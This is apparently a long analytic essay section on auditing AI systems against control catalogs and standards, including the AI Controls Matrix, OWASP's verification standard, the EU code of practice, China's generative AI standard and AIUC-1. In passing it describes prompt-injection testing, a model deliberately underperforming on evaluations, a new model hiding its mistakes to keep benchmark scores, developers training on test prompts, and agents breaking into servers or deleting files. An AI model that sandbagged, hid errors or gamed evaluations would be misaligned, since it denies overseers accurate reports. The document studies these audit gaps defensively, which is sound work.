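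Financial auditing provides one of the better natural experiments. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required larger listed companies in the United States to get an auditor's opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, issued a long and detailed standard for the work in 2004. Companies complained that auditors were testing huge numbers of controls, many of them trivial.

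The board replaced it in 2007 with the shorter Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors had to start with the financial statements, work out where a serious error could plausibly occur, and concentrate on the controls that would prevent or catch it. They no longer had to give a separate opinion on management's assessment of its controls. Each company has its own controls, so neither standard was a control catalog. The reform changed how many controls auditors tested and how they chose them.

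The average company's yearly cost of complying with this part of the law fell by about a fifth, from roughly $2.9 million to $2.3 million, according to a survey the Securities and Exchange Commission published in 2009. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since companies and auditors were getting used to the work and the commission had issued its own guidance for managers in 2007. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that audit fees also became more closely aligned with clients' risk of fraud, as one would expect if auditors were shifting hours from safe companies to risky ones.

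It is less clear whether the audits remained good enough. The board's inspectors reviewed 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 (15%) the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion on internal controls. The next year the figure was 22%. Both figures come from after the reform, so they can't show whether audits got worse. The board also tends to inspect riskier audits, so the figures may not be typical of all audits.

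Auditors often made mistakes in testing management reviews, in which a senior person looks over a set of figures and investigates anything odd. A review like this is a broad control that can replace dozens of narrow checks, so an auditor who wants to test fewer controls has good reason to rely on it. Some auditors tested it by confirming that the manager had signed the document. In 2013 the board warned them that a signature alone is little or no evidence that the review works. To test the control properly, an auditor has to find out what the manager looked for, what would have seemed odd, and what happened when something did.

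Auditing Standard No. 5 therefore supports selective testing, provided auditors do more work on each remaining control. If they test fewer controls without spending more time on each, they save money but learn less.

### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a basic security certificate, mainly for organizations that can't afford a more elaborate one. It has five control themes: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and protection against malware. To get the basic certificate, an organization fills in a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. The more demanding Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on technical tests.

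Counted by its five themes, the scheme has the shortest list so far, but the requirements under each theme are quite exact. For instance, an organization must install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days of their release, which is much harder to satisfy with a vague document than a duty to manage updates "appropriately". The list is short mainly because the scheme covers a small subject. It aims to stop common attacks that use readily available tools and does not address determined, well-funded attackers.

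Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls at least partly mitigated nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the scheme serves its narrow purpose, but the researchers knew that the controls were in place, whereas a company might pass the questionnaire and then fail to update half of its laptops.

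According to the UK government, organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But nobody assigned the certificates at random, and organizations that get one are probably more careful in other ways too.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that careless organizations make five times as many claims as careful ones and that the certificate itself has no effect. If 90% of certified organizations are careful but only 40% of the others are, the certified group will make 59% fewer claims. Selection of that strength would account for a large part of the 92%. To produce the rest, the certificate would have to reduce claims by about 81%, assuming it had the same proportional effect on careful and careless organizations. For selection alone to produce the full 92%, the differences between the certified and uncertified groups would have to be much more extreme.

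Other differences could push the figure either way. Small UK organizations that certify can get cyber insurance automatically, and some may never claim because they forget they have it. But some organizations get the certificate because a customer or a government contract requires it, and they may be no more careful than average. Comparing claims from the same organizations before and after certification would help, as would a trial that offered free certification to randomly selected small firms.

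Even a perfect trial of this kind would test whether the scheme works, not whether five themes work better than fifty. It also couldn't separate the effect of a short list from the effect of choosing five things that matter and specifying them well.

### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors probably also pass items without reading them, because the habit depends on time and paperwork and has little to do with nursing homes. One remedy is to require a note of the evidence behind every pass, as Australia did. This is feasible for the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001's Annex A. For the 247 entries in the AI Controls Matrix, Australia's experience suggests that auditors would need to group their explanations, perhaps by the matrix's 18 domains, though a grouped explanation can hide the fact that a control wasn't examined.

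The makeup of the audit team probably matters too. If a team with a pharmacist finds pharmacy problems, a team of information security specialists will presumably find many weak passwords but may report little about a model that gives dangerous medical advice. A signature on an AI risk assessment deserves as much suspicion as one on a management review.

The success of Cyber Essentials should carry over to the ordinary computers around an AI system, since servers that run language models need updates like any others. The scheme is less suited to the model itself, because it works largely by countering well-known attacks that have standard fixes. There is no update an organisation can install within 14 days that reliably stops a model from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

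The Australian result about broad standards is the hardest to transfer to AI audits. Inspectors there mostly judged things they could see or ask about, and nurses share years of training in what good care looks like. Inspectors sometimes asked themselves whether they would be happy for their own mother to live in the home. AI auditors have no equivalent question to settle whether a general-purpose model is safe enough, and they can't observe a model as directly as inspectors can observe a home. A broad control such as "define and document verification and validation measures" might therefore produce less agreement among auditors than "homelike environment" did among inspectors, or agreement only about whether the document exists.

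American inspectors had to check everything by hand, so their experience may exaggerate the cost of a long list whose entries software can verify.

The Australian study would be fairly easy to repeat for audits of AI. Two teams could audit the same company at the same time without conferring, once with a short catalog and once with a long one, and report kappa for each control. If the company agreed to plant a few known faults in its systems and records beforehand, the study could also measure how many of them each team found.

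## How organizations and auditors use AI catalogs in practice

AI auditing has no equivalent of the nursing-home studies, because no published study has followed auditors through an AI audit and recorded which controls they examined, how long they spent on each, or how many they approved without checking. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from the contents of the catalogs, the instructions auditors get, and the rules for awarding certificates.

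### What the AI Controls Matrix contains

The Cloud Security Alliance made the AI Controls Matrix by extending its older catalog for cloud computing, the Cloud Controls Matrix. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes three types of control: AI-specific, cloud-specific, and related to both. The origin of the controls also helps show how much of the list is about AI. Bregkou calls the AI matrix a superset of the cloud one, which has 207 controls according to *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). That means about 40 of the AI matrix's 247 controls were added for AI. Thirteen of them make up Model Security, the only domain that the cloud catalog lacks.

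| Part of the AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1 | Controls | Share | Hours in an 80-hour audit, divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the cloud catalog | 207 | 84% | 67 |
| Added for AI, in the Model Security domain | 13 | 5% | 4 |
| Added for AI, in other domains | About 27 | 11% | 9 |

The last column is only arithmetic, since real auditors may not divide their time equally.

Version 1.1 made the matrix longer but apparently didn't increase the part that is unique to AI. *クラウドセキュリティアライアンスのAIセキュリティガバナンス* (小川 [Ogawa], 2025), a slide deck from the Alliance's Japanese chapter, gives the cloud catalog's earlier size as 197 controls, 46 fewer than the AI matrix had at the time. The cloud catalog has since gained ten controls and the AI matrix four, so the difference is now 40. This may be because the Alliance moved some controls it had written for AI into the cloud catalog. If so, the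 difference understates how much of the matrix concerns AI.

Much of the matrix covers general infrastructure, as a comparison with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, shows. AIUC-1 leaves ordinary IT security to other certificates. Bregkou found that 104 of the matrix's entries have no counterpart in AIUC-1 and attributes 97 of those, or 39% of the whole matrix, to deliberate exclusions such as physical security, human resources and business continuity. A company already certified in those subjects could therefore have a much shorter AI audit, although the total work for both certificates might be about the same.

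The shared controls matter in an AI audit because someone who steals an administrator's password may also be able to steal the model. Some Model Security controls don't address the model's behavior. MDS-13, for example, covers storing model files in a secure format, and a company could meet it with a model that gives bad medical advice. The control on checking a model's output is in a different domain, application security.

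### The instructions for auditors

A control's origin also doesn't determine what an auditor does with it. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate audit guidelines for five kinds of organization: model providers, companies that run AI platforms, application builders, customers, and cloud providers. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the control on application security testing requires a testing strategy with acceptance criteria, which could apply to any software. But under the accompanying steps, the auditor looks for adversarial testing, including attempts to extract the model or poison its training data, and checks that the company dealt with the findings.

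Some of these steps are demanding. For the control on secure development, the auditor obtains a full inventory of the models the company developed or changed during the period and checks it against training job logs for missing models. The auditor then picks a sample and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. This makes it hard for a company to pass by preparing one model well and not disclosing the others.

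Other steps mostly involve checking paperwork. The control on output validation requires the organization to filter or block unwanted output. Its seven steps cover whether processes, documentation, technical controls, red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks on the model) and metrics exist, and whether the organization acts on the results. No step explicitly requires the auditor to send the model a prompt. One step does require the auditor to verify that the controls are effective. A determined auditor could use that requirement to justify testing the model's behavior, but a less determined one could accept the organization's own figures.

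The matrix also shows that a long list can contain very broad entries. The whole text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents," which doesn't distinguish between an agent that can read email, one that can spend money and one that can change a database. The guidelines add some specifics, such as evaluating whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

Detailed guidance makes the controls harder to satisfy trivially, but it takes time to follow. The first 16 controls in the model-provider guidelines have 86 numbered steps, or between five and six each. At that rate, all 247 controls would have about 1,300 steps, and an auditor with 80 hours would have less than four minutes for each. Many steps also include several checks. Auditors must therefore be selective, and the guidelines give them some room to do this because they call for professional judgment.

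### STAR for AI

Most organizations that use the matrix will probably start by auditing themselves. STAR for AI, the Alliance's assurance program, has two levels. At Level 1, an organization fills in a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes the answers in a public registry, without a third-party audit. Version 1.1 of the questionnaire has 320 questions, about 1.3 per control. In the cloud version that Ogawa describes, the provider answers yes or no and can describe how it implements the control.

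A "yes" in such a questionnaire is weak evidence, since a company employee writes it. Publishing the answers still has some value because customers can compare providers without sending each one their own questionnaire, and a false public statement could embarrass the company after an incident.

The Alliance also offers a scored version of Level 1, called Valid-AI-ted. According to Ogawa, the original cloud service, which began in May 2025, uses a language model to score a provider's descriptions against the Alliance's implementation guidelines. A provider that passes gets a badge in the registry. The Alliance extended the service to the AI questionnaire in November 2025.

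This probably catches blank, irrelevant and careless answers, which few human readers would find among 320. But the scoring model is given only the description, not the service, so the score is better evidence of how well a company describes its controls than of how well they work. Suppose two companies write that they test every release against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. One runs thousands of attacks, and the other runs ten old ones. If their descriptions are equally detailed, their scores should be about the same. The implementation guidelines are public, so a company could also have its own language model revise its answers until they match the guidelines.

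Level 2 involves a third party, but what it examines has changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* dates the launch to November 20, 2025. To qualify, an organization needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had gone through the automated scoring. The outside auditor had therefore examined the management system, with its 38 listed controls, while the company itself supplied the evidence for the matrix's much longer list. Reavis had announced this arrangement three months earlier as a "provisional" Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's later *CSA STAR for AI* page does not use that word in its description.

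The program has since moved toward audits against the matrix itself. In March 2026 the Alliance released the *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) for certification bodies, and a companion, *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026), for accountants who issue SOC 2 reports on service companies' security. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, one route to Level 2 now extends an existing information security certificate through the matrix and doesn't require ISO/IEC 42001. Another route still uses that standard. A customer comparing two Level 2 listings should therefore check the route and the date, because the auditors may have examined quite different things.

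### How organizations shorten the list

Few organizations apply every control in a long catalog. A firm that buys a finished AI product, for example, can reasonably use its Statement of Applicability to exclude the controls on documenting AI training.

An organization justifies leaving out a control by citing its own risk assessment, so if the assessment is wrong, a needed control can be missing. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails and rates the risk of hidden instructions in those emails as negligible. It then has no reason to add a control against them. Its Statement of Applicability matches its risk assessment, so an auditor who only compares the two documents will find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the auditor has to know enough about chatbots to dispute the rating.

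An organization using the AI Controls Matrix selects controls by its role as well as by system. The spreadsheet marks who typically owns each control, so a bank that rents a model can leave some controls to the developer. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but it can leave neither company responsible for some tests. The developer might test the model without the bank's tools, and the bank might assume that the developer's tests cover them. Each company could then pass its own audit even though nobody had tested the model and tools together, as customers use them.

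*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives a rare published example of a team selecting controls for an AI system. A SIEM collects security logs and raises alerts, and this one also has a language model that can respond to threats. The team started with 104 risk templates and identified 30 that applied. It then chose 65 controls, 55 from a general baseline of 132 and ten from a separate family of AI controls. The AI controls make up 15% of the selection, almost the same as the share of additions in the AI Controls Matrix.

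The AI part of the system had four of the 30 risks but needed 14 controls, tying with application security for the largest set, so the number of risks was a poor guide to how many controls it needed. One of the four, "emergent properties" of AI and autonomous technology, was rated critical, the highest rating. The team linked it to AI governance, risk mapping, monitoring of the controls, approval for privileged actions and change tracking. Most of these concern how the organization manages the AI, but approval lets a person stop a bad action before it happens. The planned evidence includes logs of the AI's decisions, which are more useful than a policy but can't show how the model would respond to an attack nobody has tried yet.

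This is one team's plan for one product. It shows what the team selected, and an outside auditor might have spent the time elsewhere.

### Levels, overlays and priorities

Other catalogs build the selection into the document. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, does this in version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects such as training data, agents, robustness to attack, and the model's behavior. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3:

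- **Level 1** is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- **Level 2** is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. OWASP advises most systems in production to meet at least this level.
- **Level 3** is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other systems that sophisticated attackers might target.

An organization picks a target level based on its system's risk profile, then works through the requirements for that level. OWASP intends every requirement to be testable, and a research wiki lists audit steps, tools and known gaps for each one. This improves on wording like "appropriate measures" and makes the standard easier to use during development, when engineers can still change the design.

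Testable requirements can still be easy to meet. OWASP's example of a testable requirement is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the passwords or keys an agent uses to identify itself, and changing them regularly limits the damage if someone steals one. Two auditors would probably agree on whether a schedule exists and whether the company follows it. But the company defines the schedule, so changing the credentials once every five years would satisfy the wording.

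The choice of level has the same weakness as the Statement of Applicability. A company might call its coding assistant an internal tool and aim for Level 1, even if the assistant can change the software that customers depend on. Before accepting the label, an auditor should ask what the system can do, which matters much more than how many users it has or whether they are employees.

In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard argues that the standard fills a gap because governance documents alone don't prove that controls work. Beard works for LRQA, an assurance company that sells security services and benefits if customers want more testing. The argument still applies to the two-page test file in the earlier example, which would look fine to a committee that reviewed only policies. OWASP presents the standard as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, and leaves governance and risk assessment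 to them.

NIST uses a different method, called an overlay, to adapt SP 800-53, its thousand-entry security catalog. An overlay is a set of SP 800-53 controls tailored to a particular kind of system. Creating one involves choosing the controls that matter for that kind of system, filling in values that the catalog leaves open, and adding guidance. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* introduces NIST's project to write overlays for AI, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The project began with an August 2025 concept paper that proposed separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and AI developers.

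The overlays move part of the selection of controls from the organization to NIST, which isn't seeking certification. A company that uses an AI agent wouldn't have to work out which of a thousand controls apply. But someone has to update each overlay as the technology changes, and agents change especially quickly. The overlays also start from a security catalog, so they are well suited to protecting a model from theft and sabotage, but a secure model can still invent facts or treat people unfairly.

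Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's AI framework for general-purpose models. Their risk-management profile covers the framework's subcategories in detail but marks some tasks as high priority, such as setting limits for unacceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, red-teaming the model, and tracking serious risks that nobody can measure yet. Tracking these risks is useful because an organization that records only measurable risks may leave out the worst ones.

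A priority list helps an auditor who can't examine everything, much as the auditor in the 80-hour illustration did better by concentrating on 24 controls. But it doesn't make the controls any narrower. A company could mark the same high-priority red-teaming step as done after an afternoon with two employees or after several months with outside experts.

### Automated evidence

Software can make a long list of controls easier to manage by collecting evidence automatically. For example, a control might require administrators to log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A program checks the login system every night, records which accounts require the second factor, links the result to the control and alerts someone if an account fails. The auditor can then review a year of results instead of one screenshot from the week before the audit.

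Ogawa presents automation as a response to a heavy compliance burden that hasn't led to real improvements in security. The slides cite a 2023 survey by the security firm Coalfire in which 60% of users of governance and compliance tools still managed everything in spreadsheets. The Alliance plans continuous monitoring, automated tests of controls and language models that analyze audit evidence. In August 2026 it released the *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), which contains the controls, questionnaire and implementation guidelines in formats that automated tools can read.

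Software can check several of the secure deployment steps in the model-provider guidelines, such as whether the company signs its software packages, scans them before release and replaces its secret keys on time. But a step under risk-based planning requires the auditor to assess whether the plan takes proper account of the model's uses and potential impacts. A program can confirm that a manager approved the plan, and a language model might detect that it omits an obvious use, but neither would show whether anyone ran the tests the plan describes.

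Automation makes it easy to mistake complete evidence for good evidence. Suppose a dashboard marks 240 of 247 controls green because it found a document or a correct setting for each. The seven red controls will get attention, but the most serious fault could be in a red-teaming report that the software marked green as soon as it was uploaded. One remedy is to show whether each result comes from a setting, a document or a test of the model.

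Some tests of the model could also be automated, with a program sending a fixed set of prompts to each new version and recording the failures. This would check the model's behavior more directly than reviewing its documentation does, though developers who know the prompts can train the model to pass.

### What is known about certification audits

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certification bodies, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a first certification has two stages. Auditors review the documents and judge whether the organization is ready, then return to evaluate whether the management system works in practice. They examine samples of evidence, and the certification body must decide how much time the audit needs based on factors such as the client's size and complexity.

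If staff numbers and sites mostly determine the audit time, a company that adds fifty controls to its Statement of Applicability may get few extra audit hours. A small developer might have 30 employees and a model that millions of people use, so an audit based on its headcount could be far too short for its risks. A certification body can add time for complexity, but it competes for clients with other bodies that may quote fewer days.

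The yearly surveillance audits don't have to cover the whole system. This is reasonable for policies that change slowly, but a developer may replace its model several times between visits. The certificate stays valid even though the auditor may never sample the tests of a particular release.

For broad controls, the most important part of ISO/IEC 42006 is probably the requirement that auditors be competent in AI, because they need to be able to recognize an inadequate test plan. In September 2025, Ogawa listed the need for advanced knowledge of AI security and the lack of stable criteria as problems for auditors who use the AI Controls Matrix. The criteria weren't stable because the guidelines were still being developed. The Alliance has since finished its audit guidelines, so that problem has presumably eased.

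Experts still consider audit methods unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere helped identify and rank the work that would most improve AI security. Developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The agenda discloses that several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells both services. RAND arranged independent peer review to manage the conflict of interest.

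No survey measures how often companies pass AI controls with documents alone. The interviews by McCormack and colleagues come closest because they describe audits that focused on keeping documents, but those audits were mainly about information security. Certification bodies could provide better data without naming their clients by publishing, for each control in Annex A, how many audits sampled it, how many found a nonconformity, and whether the evidence was a document, an interview or a test. If audits almost never found a nonconformity with A.6.2.4 and the evidence was nearly always a document, that would strongly suggest that companies were passing it with documents alone.

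Researchers could run a cheaper study using the STAR registry by choosing companies that claim to block prompt injection, getting their permission, and attacking their services with the same set of prompts. If companies with high questionnaire scores resisted no more attacks than those with low scores, customers would have little reason to rely on the scores to judge that risk.

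## Standards that require tests of the model itself

A bank's loan model does one job, so its developers can list most of the ways it might go wrong. People use a general-purpose model for jobs its developer never considered, and it may have abilities that nobody has noticed yet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the capabilities, uses and risks of such systems as "difficult to identify in full". If that is right, a catalog of controls covers only the behavior its writers foresaw, and splitting those controls more finely wouldn't add what the writers missed.

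### Controls that don't depend on foresight

A control can require a search for unforeseen behavior without specifying what the search should find. For example, a standard could require a developer to give ten skilled people full access to the model for a month and have them report whatever goes wrong. Developers usually call this open-ended red-teaming or adversarial testing.

A test that finds no harmful behavior is hard to interpret. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its conversations. Testers who hold n random conversations see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 1,000, that probability is under 10%. Yet a model with a million conversations a day would do the harmful thing about 100 times daily. The testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Skilled testers do much better than random sampling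 because they look where they expect trouble, but then the result again depends on foresight. They might also see the behavior and not recognize it as harmful.

An open-ended search is also a very broad control. The standard can't specify what the search will find, so it has to specify how much effort the search requires, or a cursory search would meet the standard.

Another reply is that some controls limit the damage whatever the model does. If an agent can't reach the payment system, nobody has to predict why it might misuse that system. Ee and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for this reason, as in nuclear power and computer security. One of their examples also shows why counting controls can mislead. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms, which a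 catalog would have counted as four controls, but the accident disabled three of them. The fall disengaged one, and the breakup of the plane made two more useless. The fourth, a switch, prevented the explosion.

Ee and colleagues proposed three ways to organize safeguards for the most capable models: by function (the type of activity, such as governance), by life-cycle stage, and by threat. A list of functions can make it hard to see which threats it covers, and a list of life-cycle stages can omit activities that belong to no particular stage. A list of threats deals only with adversaries, so it would miss a model that causes harm when nobody is attacking or misusing it.

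A 2023 paper found no AI equivalent of SP 800-53 and recommended that NIST or an industry body write a detailed catalog. The AI Controls Matrix, OWASP's standard and NIST's overlay project have since filled part of the gap, mostly for security. The more demanding requirements for testing a model's behavior are in documents from European and Chinese authorities and an insurance startup.

### A process, a test or a result

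Controls on testing differ in how much they leave to the organization. A process control, such as A.6.2.4, requires the organization to have a testing process. A test control specifies a test the organization must run, and a result control specifies a result the model must reach.

A process control for hidden instructions in web pages might require "a procedure for testing resistance to prompt injection". A test control might require the company to run 500 listed attacks on every release and report how many succeed, and a result control might require the model to resist 99% of them. The result control is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork. Writing it also takes the most knowledge, and a fixed list of attacks still goes out of date.

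NIST's suggestion to set minimum performance thresholds looks like a result control but isn't, because the organization chooses them.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter has 10 commitments, divided into 32 measures. These are fewer than the entries in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but they fill about 40 pages with their appendices, and much of the detail is about how to test.

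Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types such as "risks to public health". To help, the chapter gives "non-exhaustive" lists of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that could be sources of risk.

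For each risk, Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". These must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". An existing standard therefore requires the kind of search that answers the argument about foresight. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has written an example company framework for the code, with separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and integrating their findings.

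Each search, however, starts from a risk that the company has already identified, because its stated purpose is "to improve the understanding of the systemic risk". A team looking for unexpected ways to misuse the model in cyberattacks might never notice that the model encourages people to stop taking their medication.

The chapter is much more exact about effort than most catalogs:

- The tests must be accurate, reproducible, and a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test.
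- Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools that customers are likely to give it.
- They must use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming.
- They get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.
- Qualified outsiders must also test the model, with some exceptions.
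- The company sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The two-page test file from the earlier example would fail most of these requirements, so they work as test controls even though they rarely name a test. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond "best practice", so the requirement should become stricter as methods improve, unlike the old rule on CGI scripts. People can disagree about what is state of the art, as with any open standard. But the AI Office receives reports from every company that signs, so it could develop a consistent view more easily than auditors at competing firms.

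The company still mostly decides what result is required. Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable "systemic risk tiers", including at least one the model hasn't reached, and decides how to use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if it judges that the risk is. The company has to justify its tiers, include a safety margin and explain to the AI Office any later change. Its first framework is due four weeks after it notifies the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release, by which time it may already know some of the test results.

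A capable model could therefore do serious harm without its developer breaching the code. Suppose a company decides that the risk of cyberattacks becomes unacceptable when a model can attack a national power grid without human help. A model that helps an amateur break into a small hospital's network would fall below that tier. The AI Office could reject the company's justification for the tier, but the code's wording alone doesn't rule it out.

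Everyday failures could more easily go unchecked. The chapter covers only "systemic" risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. The company has to consider false content when it looks for risks, but it might reasonably conclude that invented legal citations don't meet that definition. It could conclude the same about an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files.

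A company can also skip the outside testers if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code came out, even if it never went through the full assessment, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that hides its mistakes, unlike its predecessor, might still get the same benchmark scores, so outsiders might never test it.

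The chapter also applies to few companies. Its chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter covers models, not the systems other businesses build with them. Developers have to consider the systems a model could foreseeably be used in when they assess it, but a bank that connects a rented model to its customers' accounts has no duties under this chapter. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

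### China's standard for generative AI

China has gone further toward specifying results. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and authorities can use it when services file or register with them.

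An appendix lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and the promotion of terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. The main text requires that the "qualified rate of model-generated content is not less than 90 percent". An output qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks.

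A second appendix, marked "for Reference", describes the tests.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 that people check, and 1,000 that software checks | At least 90% of outputs qualify in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

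The bank for generated content needs at least 50 questions for each type of risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The provider must update all three banks at least once a month.

This standard is much harder to satisfy with a policy document. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't rely on a filter to remove bad answers. The standard also includes questions that the model should answer, because without them a model could pass by refusing everything. These questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

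However, the pass marks are averages, so a model can fail completely on one subject without lowering its average much. Suppose a model promotes terrorism whenever prompted to but otherwise answers perfectly. If the bank for generated content has the minimum 50 questions on terrorism, the model fails 50 of 2,000 and scores about 97.5%. If the refusal bank has the minimum 20, the model refuses the other 480 of 500, or 96%. A random sample of 300 questions from the refusal bank would still show a refusal rate of at least 95% about 19 times in 20, so the model would usually pass all three tests.

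A regulator could still object under the main text, which requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and providers to fix safety problems promptly. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would solve the problem more directly, although 20 questions are too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

The provider also writes the questions and the criteria for judging the answers, so it could raise its score by writing easy questions. One safety measure the standard suggests is using a bank of risk questions to "optimize the model" and then testing it again. The standard has a different name for the bank used in the safety assessment, but its requirements on training and output don't include keeping the two banks separate, so a provider could train its model on the test questions. The EU code, by contrast, lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a test is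 valid.

The larger gap is that the tests judge the content a model generates, while many of the risks from capable models come from the actions they take. An agent could break into another company's server to get data for a report, and the report would still pass if its content was polite, accurate and lawful. The list also has no separate entry for help with biological weapons, though broad entries such as "endangering national security" might cover it.

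It is uncertain how strictly authorities apply the standard. According to an introductory note to the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition and rapid release of models in China.

### AIUC-1 and repeated testing

AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents that Bregkou compared with the AI Controls Matrix, combines a fairly short list of controls with repeated tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched it in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

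Most of AIUC-1's controls sound like those in other catalogs. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's summary, lists requirements to implement safeguards against leaking personal data and against exposing one customer's data to another. A company could implement safeguards that hardly work, but AIUC-1 differs from other catalogs in the evidence it requires. BSI, a British standards and certification body that audits companies' operational controls for the scheme, describes certification as "combining adversarial testing with structured audit". The security part covers prompt injection and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

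Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes for a podcast episode with the startup and the auditing firm Schellman, mentions "thousands of adversarial simulations" and describes the outcome as pass or fail. Technical retests are quarterly between annual audits.

An agent with a perfect test score could still be successfully attacked. In a hypothetical test, an agent resists all 3,000 attacks. An agent that gives in to 1 attack in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of getting the same score, so the test can't quite rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which a fixed set of simulations doesn't capture.

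Simulated attacks are less useful for finding mistakes that an agent makes without an attacker. An agent might ignore every malicious instruction but delete the wrong database after a badly worded request from a well-meaning user. Other tests or documents might cover such mistakes under reliability, but a high score against attacks wouldn't show that the agent is reliable.

Quarterly testing is a big improvement on an annual audit, but it can still miss versions of the model. If a company replaced its agent's model every month, and the annual audit and three retests each covered a different version, eight of the 12 versions would go without a certification test. Requiring a new test after any major change would leave fewer versions untested than a fixed schedule, at least if the company couldn't decide for itself what counts as major.

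The scheme also links certification to insurance through Lloyd's of London, which the podcast notes describe as giving the tester "skin in the game". If lenient testing leads to more claims, someone connected to the scheme loses money. That could counteract the pressure on auditors to please their clients. The incentive also extends to failures that nobody foresaw, because those can lead to claims too. But insurers only care about losses that the policy covers. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never learn that the rejection was wrong, and so may never make a claim.

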